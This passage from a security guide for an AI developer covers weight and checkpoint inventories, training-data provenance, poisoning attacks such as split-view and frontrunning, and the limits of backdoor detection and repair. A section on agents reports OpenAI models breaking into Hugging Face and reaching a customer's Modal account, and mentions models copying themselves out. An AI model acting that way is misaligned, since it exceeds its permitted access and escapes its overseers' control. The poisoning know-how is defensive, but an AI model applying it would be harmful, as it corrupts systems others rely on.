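The owner should be a named person, because when a team is listed, no one in particular is responsible for answering when the record is reviewed. Write access has its own row because someone who can write to a bucket can poison the company's training data, a risk beyond the theft that read access allows.

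An expiry date only helps if it triggers an action. When a rented server expires, software can delete the machine and its disk. For storage, it is safer to cut off access first and delete the contents two weeks later, so that anyone who still needs them has time to say so. The company should keep the inventory record after deleting either one, so that an investigator who finds an unfamiliar address in last month's logs can still look up the server that used it.

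### Servers that live for hours

CIS's intervals suit equipment that stays in place. If the company runs its discovery tool once a day, a rented server that exists for six hours has a 25% chance of being there during the scan, and a three-hour server has a 12.5% chance. The six-monthly review would probably miss both servers, but an hourly scan, which CIS's wording allows, would find them.

Handling unauthorised devices weekly is also too slow to protect weights. Copying 140 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, so an unauthorised server with access to the checkpoint bucket could copy the weights before anyone had read the scan results.

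The usual answer is to record each machine at the moment of its creation and refuse any machine without a record. It works roughly like this:

1. A researcher fills in a short request with the owner, purpose, data, exposure and expiry date.
2. Software checks the request, creates the server and labels it with the number of its record.
3. The cloud account's rules reject any attempt to create a server without such a label.
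4. The scheduler sends jobs only to servers with a current record, and the checkpoint storage accepts connections only from them.
5. On the expiry date, software deletes the server and closes the record.

RAND's measures for SL3 include the general principle of enforcing security policy through code instead of relying on staff to comply. Discovery scans are still necessary under this approach, but they now serve to detect ways around the rules. If a scan finds a server without a record, the company should treat it as a security incident, not as missing paperwork.

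The rules only cover the accounts that the company attaches them to. If a researcher opens a second cloud account with a personal credit card, none of the rules apply to it, and the company may find out only from an expense claim. People are more likely to do this if an approved server takes two days to arrive, so the request should take minutes. Administrators who can change the rules can also get around them, which is a reason to log rule changes somewhere those administrators can't edit.

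### Copies of the weights

The company also needs a register of the copies of its model, because a list of machines and buckets doesn't show how many copies exist. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the parameters of unreleased models, with alerts if anyone copies the parameters to an unmanaged device. A separate list of controls from RAND includes a central inventory of "production ML models". Read literally, that would leave out checkpoints, which are not in production but contain the same kind of weights.

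The number of checkpoints depends mainly on how often the hardware fails. Meta's Llama 3 run on about 16,000 GPUs had a failure about every three hours, based on figures in both *DataStates-LLM* (2026) and a post by MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. MLCommons's rule of thumb is that a failure should erase no more than 5% of the progress made since the previous one, which means saving about 20 checkpoints between expected failures. Smaller clusters fail less often. If the company's cluster fails as often as Lablup's, which is a similar size, the company should expect about 14 failures in its 46-day run and would save about 284 checkpoints under this rule. Lablup's engineers saved more often than the rule requires, and at their pace the company would save about 437.

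MLCommons puts a full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model at 912 GB, close to the estimate from Lablup's figures. Besides the weights, a checkpoint contains mostly optimiser state, the running values the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. A thief doesn't need these values to run the model, so the register should count every checkpoint as a copy of the weights.

Suppose a backup job duplicates the whole checkpoint store, the evaluation team copies the weights from every tenth checkpoint to its two servers, and six researchers each keep one copy on their own machines. With no deletion dates, the company ends the run with 602 copies. The researchers' copies are realistic. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, said that AI developers still sometimes stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

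Now suppose the company keeps only the three newest checkpoints, plus one from each full week, and backs up only the weekly ones. Evaluation copies expire after seven days, and researchers use the evaluation servers instead of their own machines.

| Location | Copies without deletion dates | Copies with a register and deletion dates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main checkpoint storage | 284 | 9 |
| Backup storage | 284 | 6 |
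| Evaluation servers | 28 | 4 |
| Researchers' machines | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 602 | 19 |

Total storage falls from about 520 TB to 14 TB, so the policy probably pays for itself. The risk of theft falls by less than the drop from 602 copies to 19 suggests. A thief needs only one copy, and a well-protected bucket holding 284 checkpoints is not much easier to steal from than one holding nine. Cutting the number of places that hold weights from ten to four matters more, especially since the six removed were the hardest to secure.

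Deleting checkpoints also makes it harder to recover from poisoned data. If the company discovers in the final week of training that one of its 12 sources was poisoned, it will want to return to a checkpoint from before the model trained on that source. With only weekly checkpoints, it could lose up to seven days of good training, or about 86,000 GPU-hours. A company that worries more about poisoning than theft might reasonably keep one checkpoint per day, as long as they all stay in the same protected store.

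Each entry in the register needs the run and training step, the location, the owner, the purpose, the accounts that can read the copy, a hash and a deletion date. It should also record which earlier copy it was made from, so that investigators can trace a leak. Staff also need to check that deleted copies are gone, because many storage systems keep snapshots or hold deleted files for a grace period. RAND notes that several companies disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

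The company also has to look for copies that nobody registered. At SL2, RAND expects an organisation either to prevent improper copies by technical means or to search its network for them regularly. A search by hash finds exact duplicates but misses altered ones. For instance, compressing the example model to four bits per parameter would reduce it to about 35 GB and change its hash. Searching for large folders is better than searching for very large files, because a checkpoint often consists of many smaller files. In MLCommons' benchmark, 64 processes each write their own part of the 70-billion-parameter checkpoint. The search should include the drives inside the GPU servers, because some clusters save checkpoints there first and copy them to shared storage later.

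### Accounts and agents that can read the weights

How private a copy of the weights is depends on which accounts can open it. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Under the EU code, which sets no specific number, signatories should authorise only the people and software that need access, and check that list at least every six months.

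The company can draw up its own list from permission settings, which show which accounts could read the weights, and access logs, which show which accounts actually read them. It can usually revoke access that an account has held for three months without using. Service accounts need particular care because nobody notices when they fall out of use. Under CIS's definition, each should serve one specific purpose and have an owner responsible for its use.

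Accounts also have keys, which leak through training data as well as code. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The search found 6,003 datasets containing 221,303 working credentials, some of which opened cloud storage buckets. Before publishing a dataset, a company should check it for the company's own keys. It should also record where each key is used so that staff can replace a leaked key without halting a training run.

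The inventory should include automated agents too. A coding agent that runs under a researcher's login can open every checkpoint the researcher can, and its activity will appear in the logs as the researcher's. Each agent should have its own account with an owner, a purpose and an expiry date. Most agents don't need to read weights.

Even then, the list may understate what an agent can reach. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also gained access to a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. Ayrey says the attack involved stolen keys. An agent without permission to read the weights can still read them if it finds a key that gives access to them, so keys left in code or shared folders count as access too. The EU code treats models as possible insiders for much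 the same reason, and the threats it covers include a model copying itself out.

### Storage that companies left open

In the best-documented case of exposed AI storage, Microsoft's AI researchers put a download link for image-recognition models in a public code repository. The link opened the entire storage account instead of just the models, the cloud security company Wiz reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* (September 2023). The account also held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft said the exposure affected no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, according to Fortune (2023).

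The researchers first published the link in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it to 2051. The link also wrongly gave full control, which exposed the company to theft and let anyone who had the link overwrite the models that other researchers were downloading.

An ordinary inventory might not have caught it, because the storage account looked private and creating the type of link the researchers used left no trace in Microsoft's cloud. Administrators had no central list of such links, and could cancel one only by replacing the key behind it, which cancelled every other link made with that key. Wiz recommends avoiding this type of link for outside sharing and keeping shared data in a separate account. The example company should switch off any form of access that it can't list.

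More recent cases involve simpler mistakes. In August 2026, researchers found an open storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many AI models. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that it held 22.72 TB, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Earlier that year, Cybernews found a bucket belonging to an AI image app with over 12 TB of media. PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026) reports that the bucket appeared to hold every file since the app's launch in 2023. It seems nobody had set a deletion date.

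AI developers with far more security staff make such mistakes too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that anyone could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files from the system behind Anthropic's website. The system made uploads public unless someone marked them private. Anthropic blamed human error and said the files did not involve its AI systems or customer data.

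None of the 2026 cases exposed model weights or, as far as is known, training data. But a checkpoint bucket uses the same kind of storage and settings, and is just as easy to leave open.

### Signs of a failing inventory

In all four cases, outsiders found the exposed files and told the company. That is the clearest sign that an inventory has failed, but there are usually earlier ones. For example, the cloud bill may include servers that no record explains. Listed owners may have left the company, or someone may keep extending expired servers without giving a reason. With nine registered checkpoints, the main store should hold about 8 TB, so if it holds 30 TB, it probably contains unregistered copies.

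If discovery scans never find an unknown device in a company where teams start new projects every week, they are probably missing part of the network. The security team can check its inventory by picking ten machines at random from the cloud bill and asking who owns each one, what it holds and when it will be shut down. If the answers take days, the records aren't much use in an emergency.

After the 302.ai exposure, TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reported that it was still unknown who maintained the storage, how long it had been open and whether anyone had copied the files. A current inventory record would have identified who maintained the storage, a history of changes to its settings would have shown how long it had been open, and access logs might have shown whether anyone had copied the files.

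## Recording and checking the sources of training data

To trace where its training data came from and check whether anyone changed it on the way, the company needs a data register with an entry for each of its 12 sources. It also needs a manifest for each dataset, listing every file with its hash and source. A record of who maintains each storage bucket doesn't include this information. CIS requires a data inventory but doesn't specify the fields, so the company has to design the register itself.

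Two sets of government guidance cover much of this work. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the first, *AI Data Security* (2025), with five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the second, on AI supply chains, in October 2025, and agencies from seven more countries co-signed a revised version in March 2026. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) hosts a copy, titled *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The main additions in the revision included quarantining and testing data before use, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026).

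### From source to training job

Put together, the two documents suggest a procedure like this:

1. The data team registers the source before anyone downloads from it.
2. A dedicated machine downloads the data once and keeps that copy as a snapshot. All later work uses the snapshot, never the live pages.
3. Software computes a hash for every file and writes the hashes into a manifest, which a named member of staff signs digitally.
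4. The snapshot waits in a staging area, on machines with no connection to the training network.
5. Software scans the snapshot, and staff read samples and anything the software flags.
6. An approver admits the accepted files, with a new signed manifest, to a store where nobody can change or overwrite them.
7. The training job checks the manifest's signature and the files' hashes before it reads any data, and stops if anything differs.

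The signature is necessary because an intruder who can change a file can often change the list of hashes next to it. To forge a signed list, the intruder would also need the signing key, which the company should keep on a machine that can't write to the data store. The NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that the record of changes be append-only, so people can add entries but not edit old ones. It also recommends quantum-resistant signature standards.

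Filtering and conversion to tokens create new files, which need their own manifests. Each new manifest should include a reference to the manifest for the source files and the version of the code that processed them. Otherwise the company could prove that its raw text was intact, but not that the token files came from that text.

Hashing the training data takes little storage or time. With SHA-256, a standard method that produces a 32-byte value, hashes for all 1.4 billion documents would take up about 45 GB. Hashes for the much larger files that contain the documents would fit in a small text file. The company should keep both, because file hashes are quicker to check and document hashes make it possible to find and remove a single page later. If each of the 64 servers can read and hash one gigabyte per second, together they can check the 6 TB of token files in about a minute and a half.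 The check is short enough that the company should run it every time, even when restarting after a hardware failure.

If the check fails, the NSA advises aborting the training run and auditing the whole database. A passed check is only useful if the files stay the same afterward, so the store has to block changes. Deletion is harder to prohibit, because a licensor may withdraw its text or a court may order the company to remove something. In that case, staff can delete the file, keep a record of its hash and the reason for deletion, and issue a new manifest that omits the file.

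### A sample register entry

Source 7 in the example is a public list of 350 million web addresses. The list's publisher reviewed the pages in 2021 and recorded a hash of each one, but left users to download the pages themselves.

| Field | Entry for source 7 |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named data engineer, with a deputy |
| Publisher and terms | University research group, research and commercial use allowed |
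| How the company got it | Its own crawler, working from the published list |
| Dates | List published June 2021, pages downloaded May 4–9, 2026 |
| Who could change it before download | Anyone who controlled a listed website |
| Publisher's hashes | Yes, for each page |
| Result of the hash check | 117 million match, 191 million differ, 42 million no longer online |
| Screening | Software version, date, number of pages flagged and who read them |
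| Decision | Matching pages admitted, the rest rejected, with the approver's name |
| Manifests | Identifiers and hashes for the snapshot, the admitted text and the token files |
| Used in | Dataset versions 3 and 4, the main training run and two small trial runs |
| Next review | Before any new download, and at least yearly |

The row on who could change the data is most likely to influence a decision. Perhaps only a few of the publisher's employees can change a licensed archive, but anyone with an account can change a web forum. The "used in" row is useless when the company creates the entry, but it becomes the most important row if the source turns out to be bad. Software should fill it in whenever a training job reads a manifest, because staff will forget.

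CIS's yearly review of the data inventory is too infrequent for sources that change. Downloading the same list again in November would bring in different pages, so the second download needs its own snapshot, manifest and hash check.

### Two attacks on public datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could get chosen content into datasets that many developers use. The first attack it describes, split-view poisoning, works on lists of web addresses such as source 7. The publisher reviews a page and lists its address, but users download the page months or years later. By then the website's owner may have stopped paying for the domain name, and whoever buys it can put anything at the listed address.

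*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* calculates that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M by spending $60 a year on expired domains. Both datasets are large lists of image links with captions, and 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some domains lapsed in that time, so an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000 on the day it was released.

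To find out whether anyone still downloaded datasets distributed as lists of image URLs, researchers bought several lapsed domains from each of ten such datasets and counted the visitors, without serving any images. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

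The second attack Carlini and colleagues describe, frontrunning, affects sites that anyone can edit and that publish regular snapshots. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when the software copied it. An attacker can predict when that will happen and edit the page shortly beforehand. The researchers estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and the median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They gave no dollar figure for this attack, since editing is free. They expected limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts to keep a real attack well below these rates, and they made no edits themselves.

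A company can detect split-view poisoning by checking each downloaded page against a hash that the publisher recorded when it reviewed the page. If the page has since been replaced, the hash will not match, and the company can reject the page. Six of the datasets began to publish hashes after the researchers reported the problem.

Hashes don't catch frontrunning because the bad edit is part of the official snapshot, and every copy of that snapshot has the correct hash. Waiting for editors to revert bad edits works better. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied its moderators' corrections, it would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. The company can do something similar itself because Wikipedia publishes its edit history. Staff can hold a snapshot in staging for two weeks and then remove any article text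 that editors reverted soon after the snapshot.

A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the file was clean at that point. NCSC-NZ likewise warns that checksums, hashes and digital signatures don't cover changes made before publication. If the company signs a manifest for a poisoned dataset, the training job will verify the manifest and load the poisoned data. General web crawls are the hardest case because nobody reviewed the pages, so even the earliest hash records only what the crawler found.

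### When the hashes don't match

Most hash mismatches have innocent causes. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million images. When they downloaded the images from the same addresses in 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the images that didn't match. The hashes of web pages may change even more often, because a new date, menu or comment count is enough to alter them. A publisher can avoid some of these mismatches by hashing only the main text of each page, as long as users extract the text in exactly the same way.

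The figures for source 7 assume that its pages changed at the same rate as those images. The company then has five choices for the 191 million pages that differ.

| Choice | Data lost | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Discard every changed page | 191 million pages | Poison already there when the publisher recorded the hash |
| Look for an archived copy that matches | Pages that no archive kept | The same, but the search takes time and may need permission |
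| Accept pages that are nearly the same | Only heavily changed pages | A short planted passage in familiar text |
| Treat changed pages as new data and screen them | Whatever screening rejects | Poison that screening misses |
| Ignore the mismatch | None | Any replaced page |

NSA recommends discarding the data. The company would then lose 62% of the pages that are still online, and it would need a list three times as long as the dataset it wants. Accepting near matches would keep more pages, but it could also let in changes that attackers design to pass a similarity check. Carlini and colleagues rejected this approach for images for that reason.

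A change of ownership is a more specific warning sign. In LAION-400M, the researchers found about 175 million images that had changed within months of the list's release. They looked for websites that had both changed images and a new owner, and found no sign of an attack. The company could discard changed pages whose domains have changed owners since 2021, and send the other changed pages to staging as new data. This would keep most of the 191 million pages, but it wouldn't catch a hacked website that still belonged to its original owner.

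### Looking for 250 documents among 1.4 billion

Since hashes can't show that data were clean to begin with, someone has to look at the data. The obvious method is to read a random sample. Suppose an attacker has placed 250 poisoned documents in the dataset, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. One document in 5.6 million is then poisoned, and the chance that a sample of *n* documents contains at least one is

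1 − (1 − 1/5,600,000)^*n*

The last column of the table assumes that a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each document.

| Documents checked | Chance of at least one poisoned document | Reading time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 1.8% | 830 hours |
| 1 million | 16% | 8,300 hours |
| 3.9 million | 50% | 32,000 hours |
| 16.8 million | 95% | 140,000 hours |

Checking 100,000 documents would take one person about half a year and would miss the poison more than 98 times out of 100. One person would need about 18 years to have an even chance of finding it. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every poisoned document on sight. If reviewers recognise only half of them, the company needs to check twice as many documents for the same chance.

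The number 250 is uncertain because it comes from smaller models and a simple backdoor. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers in the pre-training data. The triggers made the versions with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters switch language more than 98% of the time. Backdoors can therefore work in a model nearly twice the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues tested, but that doesn't establish how few documents are enough. If the true number for the example company were 2,500, an even chance would take about 390,000 documents.

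Sampling works much better on small sources. If all 250 documents were in a licensed collection of one million, a reviewer would have an even chance of finding at least one after reading about 2,800 documents, and a 92% chance after reading 10,000. The company should therefore spend most of its reading time on small collections, especially fine-tuning data.

### What screening software can find

A language model can read 3.9 million documents far faster than people can, so the harder problem is recognising which ones are poisoned. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues keeps outside data in staging until software and people have screened it. The draft calls robust detection "an open research problem", considers the best available methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and leaves open whether reliable detection is achievable. Its requirement for human review can't sensibly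 mean reading every document, since at 30 seconds each the example dataset would take about 6,500 working years.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters on fine-tuning data designed to give a model a hidden fondness for a chosen person, country or religion. One of the poisoned samples simply answers a question about what an API is with "A software intermediary." The filters removed every poisoned sample from an older attack that inserted a strange word, but none removed more than 6% of the samples from the new attack. The filters included a language model that the researchers had told exactly how the new attack worked and what it promoted.

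The filters flagged clean data about as often as the data they were meant to catch, so they did little better than guessing. One version of the language-model filter flagged 7.8% of clean samples. At that rate, it would reject about 109 million of the example company's documents. Rewriting every sample with another model didn't reliably remove the effect either.

This attack is less of a worry for pre-training than those results might suggest. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned samples, and success depended more on the share of poisoned samples than on their number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker with 250 documents among 1.4 billion would probably achieve nothing this way. But one contractor could easily supply most of a 50,000-sample fine-tuning dataset.

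*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar failure with data written by outside contributors. The researchers tried three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each sample's quality and safety. Most configurations detected no poisoned examples.

Another problem with pre-training filters, Hu and colleagues argue, is that they would need to catch nearly all of the poison. If an attacker plants 250 documents, a filter that removes 60% of them leaves 100, which was too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' tests. If the attacker plants 10,000, the filter has to remove 99% to leave the same number. Hu and colleagues also found that poison written as ordinary prose, which is harder to filter, worked far better than poison that imitated chat transcripts. For their largest model and most effective trigger, the success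 rates were 92.7% and 3.2%, respectively.

Some methods compare new data with examples that people have already verified. These methods can work, but they need a lot of verified data. *SAGE* (2026), a study of image datasets, cites one whose accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrank from 20% towards 0.5%. Even 0.5% of the company's dataset would be seven million documents. According to *SAGE*, methods that don't use verified examples tend to discard a lot of clean data.

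Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted comments. Rephrasing removed the crude kinds, such as text meant to trigger gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

Testing the finished model does not replace checking the data. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, then tried to find the triggers without access to the training data. No method reliably found every backdoor. The most successful one tried about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by how often they set off the bad behaviour, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which a defender couldn't do. For most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, a far larger share than 250 documents in a pre-training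 run.

Screening is still worth doing because it stops crude attacks, and even a simple filter makes the attacker work harder. In staging, the company can also compare each snapshot with the previous one from the same source. A website that has suddenly grown from 200 pages to 40,000, or an unusual phrase that now appears on hundreds of unrelated sites, is worth investigating. NCSC-NZ considers prevention often more effective than detection for data risks, and the research so far suggests this is right.

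### Trusting, capping and dropping sources

If neither people reviewing the data nor software can reliably find a small amount of poisoned data, the company has to make most of its decisions source by source. It can trust a source and use all of it, cap the amount it takes, or drop it.

Trust in a data source should depend on how many people can add to it and how long changes wait before publication. A licensed archive that only a few editors can change, with signed files, is a reasonable candidate for trust. NSA suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data are free from known compromise. A certificate is useful in a contract dispute, but it doesn't cover poisoned data that the supplier hasn't noticed.

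Capping the number of pages taken from a source makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the 117 million admitted pages of source 7 include 250 poisoned ones. If the company takes a random quarter of the pages, it should expect about 62 poisoned pages, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who knew about the cap could plant 1,000 pages to get about 250 through. The company would have given up 88 million pages, or just over 6% of its whole dataset, to make the attacker plant four times as many. A limit on pages per website would remove less data. If the limit were 50, an attacker would need at least five websites to get 250 pages in, and most honest sites would lose nothing.

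Dropping source 7 would remove 8.3% of the dataset. That may be acceptable for one source among 12, but dropping general web crawls often isn't. Graf and colleagues point out that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large public dataset, and all of those in FineWeb. Planted comments could reach a share of Common Crawl pages about twice as large as Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, so it would make little sense to drop Wikipedia for fear of frontrunning and then use a web crawl without limits. Removing comment sections is a precaution that loses less data, because the company keeps the articles.

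NSA is stricter, advising organisations that can't properly check web-crawled datasets not to use them until a system for establishing trust exists. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice and still have enough text. NSA also suggests trusting content only when it appears on many different websites. This may work for captioned images, but it suits text poorly because developers deliberately remove duplicates and much valuable text appears only once. An attacker who posts comments automatically can also make the same claim appear in many places.

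The example company could sensibly use signed archives in full, limit how much data it takes from each website, and drop any source whose publisher can't explain who can change it. The strictest rules should apply to fine-tuning data, because these datasets are small enough to check closely and the company can record who wrote each sample.

### Tracing a bad source

A company may learn that a source is bad from the publisher, from outside researchers or from its own staff. It probably won't find out from the model's ordinary performance, because a backdoor needn't cause the abrupt changes in accuracy that NSA suggests may point to an attacker.

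The first task is to find out whether the company's copy is affected. Suppose the publisher of a licensed archive reports in September that an intruder had access to its servers from June 10. If the company took its snapshot on May 6, and the hashes match the publisher's backups from before the break-in, the company can keep using the data. Without a dated snapshot and hashes, it would have to assume that its copy was affected.

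If the copy is affected, staff trace it forwards through the records. For source 7, the register points to dataset versions 3 and 4. The run records show that the main run and two small trials read those versions. The register of weight copies shows where the resulting checkpoints are, including all 19 remaining copies from the main run. Release records identify the chat model that the company made from the final weights, a compressed version of it, and the customers who received either one.

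Source 7 can also affect a model indirectly, in two ways that are easy to miss. The company may have trained a small model on source 7 and used it to filter or label data from the other 11 sources. It may also have used the main model to write training examples for a later model. The trace should cover both, so the register should list text from the company's own models as a source. NSA advises companies that build on other developers' models to keep track of the training data behind those models too.

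Tracing a model to its training data depends on records made during training. Every training run should store the hash of the manifest it read, the order in which it read the data, and the training step at which it saved each checkpoint. Entries for deleted checkpoints should stay in the register, because a model made from one of them may still be in use.

### Retraining or repair

The company then has to decide what to do about the affected models. The most reliable fix is to remove the source and retrain, which Graf and colleagues note may be necessary when pre-training has been poisoned. In the example, retraining would take another 46 days and 560,000 GPU-hours.

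Going back to an earlier checkpoint takes less compute if the bad source was added late in training. If the company added source 7 on day 30, it could restart from the checkpoint saved on day 28 and use about 221,000 GPU-hours for the remaining 18 days. But developers usually mix their sources from the beginning. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over the run, the model would train on the first after about four and a half hours, so every weekly checkpoint would be saved after it had trained on some of them. By day 14, it would have trained on about 76. Restarting from that day's checkpoint would save 172,000 GPU-hours compared with starting over, but the only evidence that 76 is too few to matter comes from smaller models.

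The alternative is to repair the existing model with further training on clean data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, this weakened a backdoor only slowly. Hu and colleagues tracked a backdoor through three further stages of clean training, which taught the model to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and complete computer tasks. With the most effective trigger, the backdoor's success rate in their largest model was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Hu and colleagues don't know whether a final phase of higher-quality pre-training data, which many developers now use, would weaken the backdoor more.

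In its 2025 guidance, the NSA suggests adding enough clean data during training to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. It says the method doesn't apply to a model that has already finished training. Later that year, Souly and colleagues published results that contradict this advice for backdoors.

| Response | Computing cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the source | 560,000 GPU-hours | Other sources may also contain poison |
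| Restart from day 28, if the source came in on day 30 | 221,000 GPU-hours | Depends on accurate records of what the model read |
| Restart from day 14 of an evenly mixed run | 393,000 GPU-hours | The model has already read some of the poison |
| Continue training on clean data | Depends on length | The backdoor may only weaken |
| Restrict what the model can do | Almost none | The backdoor is still there |

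Repairing a model is reasonable when the problem is general, such as a source full of nonsense or a mild slant in favour of one brand, because the company can measure whether the problem has gone away. With a backdoor, the company can't tell whether the repair worked unless it knows the trigger. If staff have the poisoned documents, they may be able to find the trigger in them and test the repaired model with it. This is another reason to keep rejected and withdrawn data in isolated storage instead of deleting them at once.

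If the company has good evidence of a deliberate backdoor in a model that can run commands or handle money, it should retrain the model. Until the new model is ready, it can withdraw the old one or limit the damage by requiring human approval for risky actions and running the model in a closed environment. Hu and colleagues recommend such limits in any case, since no developer can guarantee clean data. Customers who have downloaded the weights need a warning, because the company can't apply those limits on their machines.

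## Controlling model files, code repositories and software packages

Signed manifests don't protect against tampered training code, which can add poisoned text as the servers load the data. A malicious program on a training server can also steal checkpoints and keys, because it can usually read any that the training job can. Control 2, which covers software, therefore affects the risks of both poisoning and theft.

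The company needs to list more than installed products. Each entry should have an identifier that changes when the contents change.

| What runs | Example | Identifier | What people often miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | Altered copy of Megatron-LM | Commit (the ID of one recorded version of the code) | Edits that nobody recorded |
| Python packages | 410 packages in the main image | Name, version and file hash | Packages that other packages bring in |
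| Container images | One for each type of job | Hash of the image | Labels like "latest", which can point to a different image tomorrow |
| Scripts and settings | Launch script, data mixture | Commit | Options typed in by hand |
| Notebooks | Charts and quick tests | Owner and server | Code that someone ran and then deleted |
| Downloaded models | Classifier for filtering web text | Publisher, version and hash of every file | Program files that come with the weights |

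Researchers might have requested only 40 of the 410 packages, with the installer adding the rest as dependencies. The company should therefore compile the list from the finished image, not from their requests.

Settings belong in the inventory because changing them can do as much damage as changing code. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of the data mixture, which is the share of training that comes from each source. If someone raised the share of source 7 from 8.3% to 25%, the model would train on that source's poisoned pages three times as often, even though no data file had changed.

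### Model files that can run code

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's approach of treating models as programs, partly because nobody can tell from the weights what a model will do. Some model files are also programs in a more literal sense, because they contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading them. In 2023 and early 2024, several freely shared models turned out to contain functions that could copy out data or let attackers in.

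The best-known risky format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. When Python rebuilds an object from a pickle file, it may call functions that the file specifies. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead recommend safetensors, which stores only numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

| Format | Contents | Can loading it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Python objects | Yes |
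| PyTorch `.pth` | Weights, often with other objects | Yes, if it uses pickle, though newer PyTorch versions restrict this by default |
| NumPy `.npy` | Arrays of numbers or objects | In some cases |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and the model's structure | Yes |
| Safetensors | Numbers, with names and shapes | No |

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code needed to run the model. A standard library provides that code for common designs, but the publisher of an unusual design may supply Python files alongside the weights, and some loading tools will run them if the user agrees. The company should review those files as it would any other software package.

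Suppose a researcher wants to use a downloaded classifier to filter web text. The company could bring it in like this:

1. The researcher requests an exact version from a named publisher.
2. An isolated machine with no keys or company data downloads the files and records their hashes.
3. A scanner checks the files for instructions that would run code.
4. The machine converts the weights to safetensors.
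5. Staff check on another machine that the converted model gives the expected answers.
6. An approver signs the new files into an internal store, and software wipes the isolated machine.

Conversion is more dependable than scanning because a scanner can miss a disguised instruction, whereas the new format cannot contain instructions. But malicious code in the original file may run when the machine loads it for conversion, so that machine must hold nothing worth stealing.

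Conversion also preserves any backdoor the model learned in training, because it copies the weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention a demonstration in which someone altered a popular model to spread misinformation, then uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. Checking the publisher would catch the misleading name, but not a backdoor in the real publisher's model. The example company can limit the damage by using downloaded models only for filtering and labelling, and by comparing their decisions with a second model's.

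### An internal mirror for packages

Python developers usually install packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. The installer normally fetches the newest version of a package unless the project specifies one. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), roughly 40–50% of installs of LiteLLM, a popular package for sending requests to different AI models, fetched the newest version this way.

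The company can instead run a mirror, an internal server with copies of approved packages, and stop its machines from installing anything from elsewhere. (The mirror itself can become a way out of the network, a problem for the network rules.) A new package version would go through these steps:

1. The mirror holds back the version for three days after its release.
2. Software scans it for known flaws and malicious code, and a member of staff checks who publishes it and what else it installs.
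3. The mirror stores the approved file, and the project's lock file records its hash.
4. A build machine assembles the container image from the lock file, without internet access, and signs the image.
5. The scheduler refuses to start any unsigned image.

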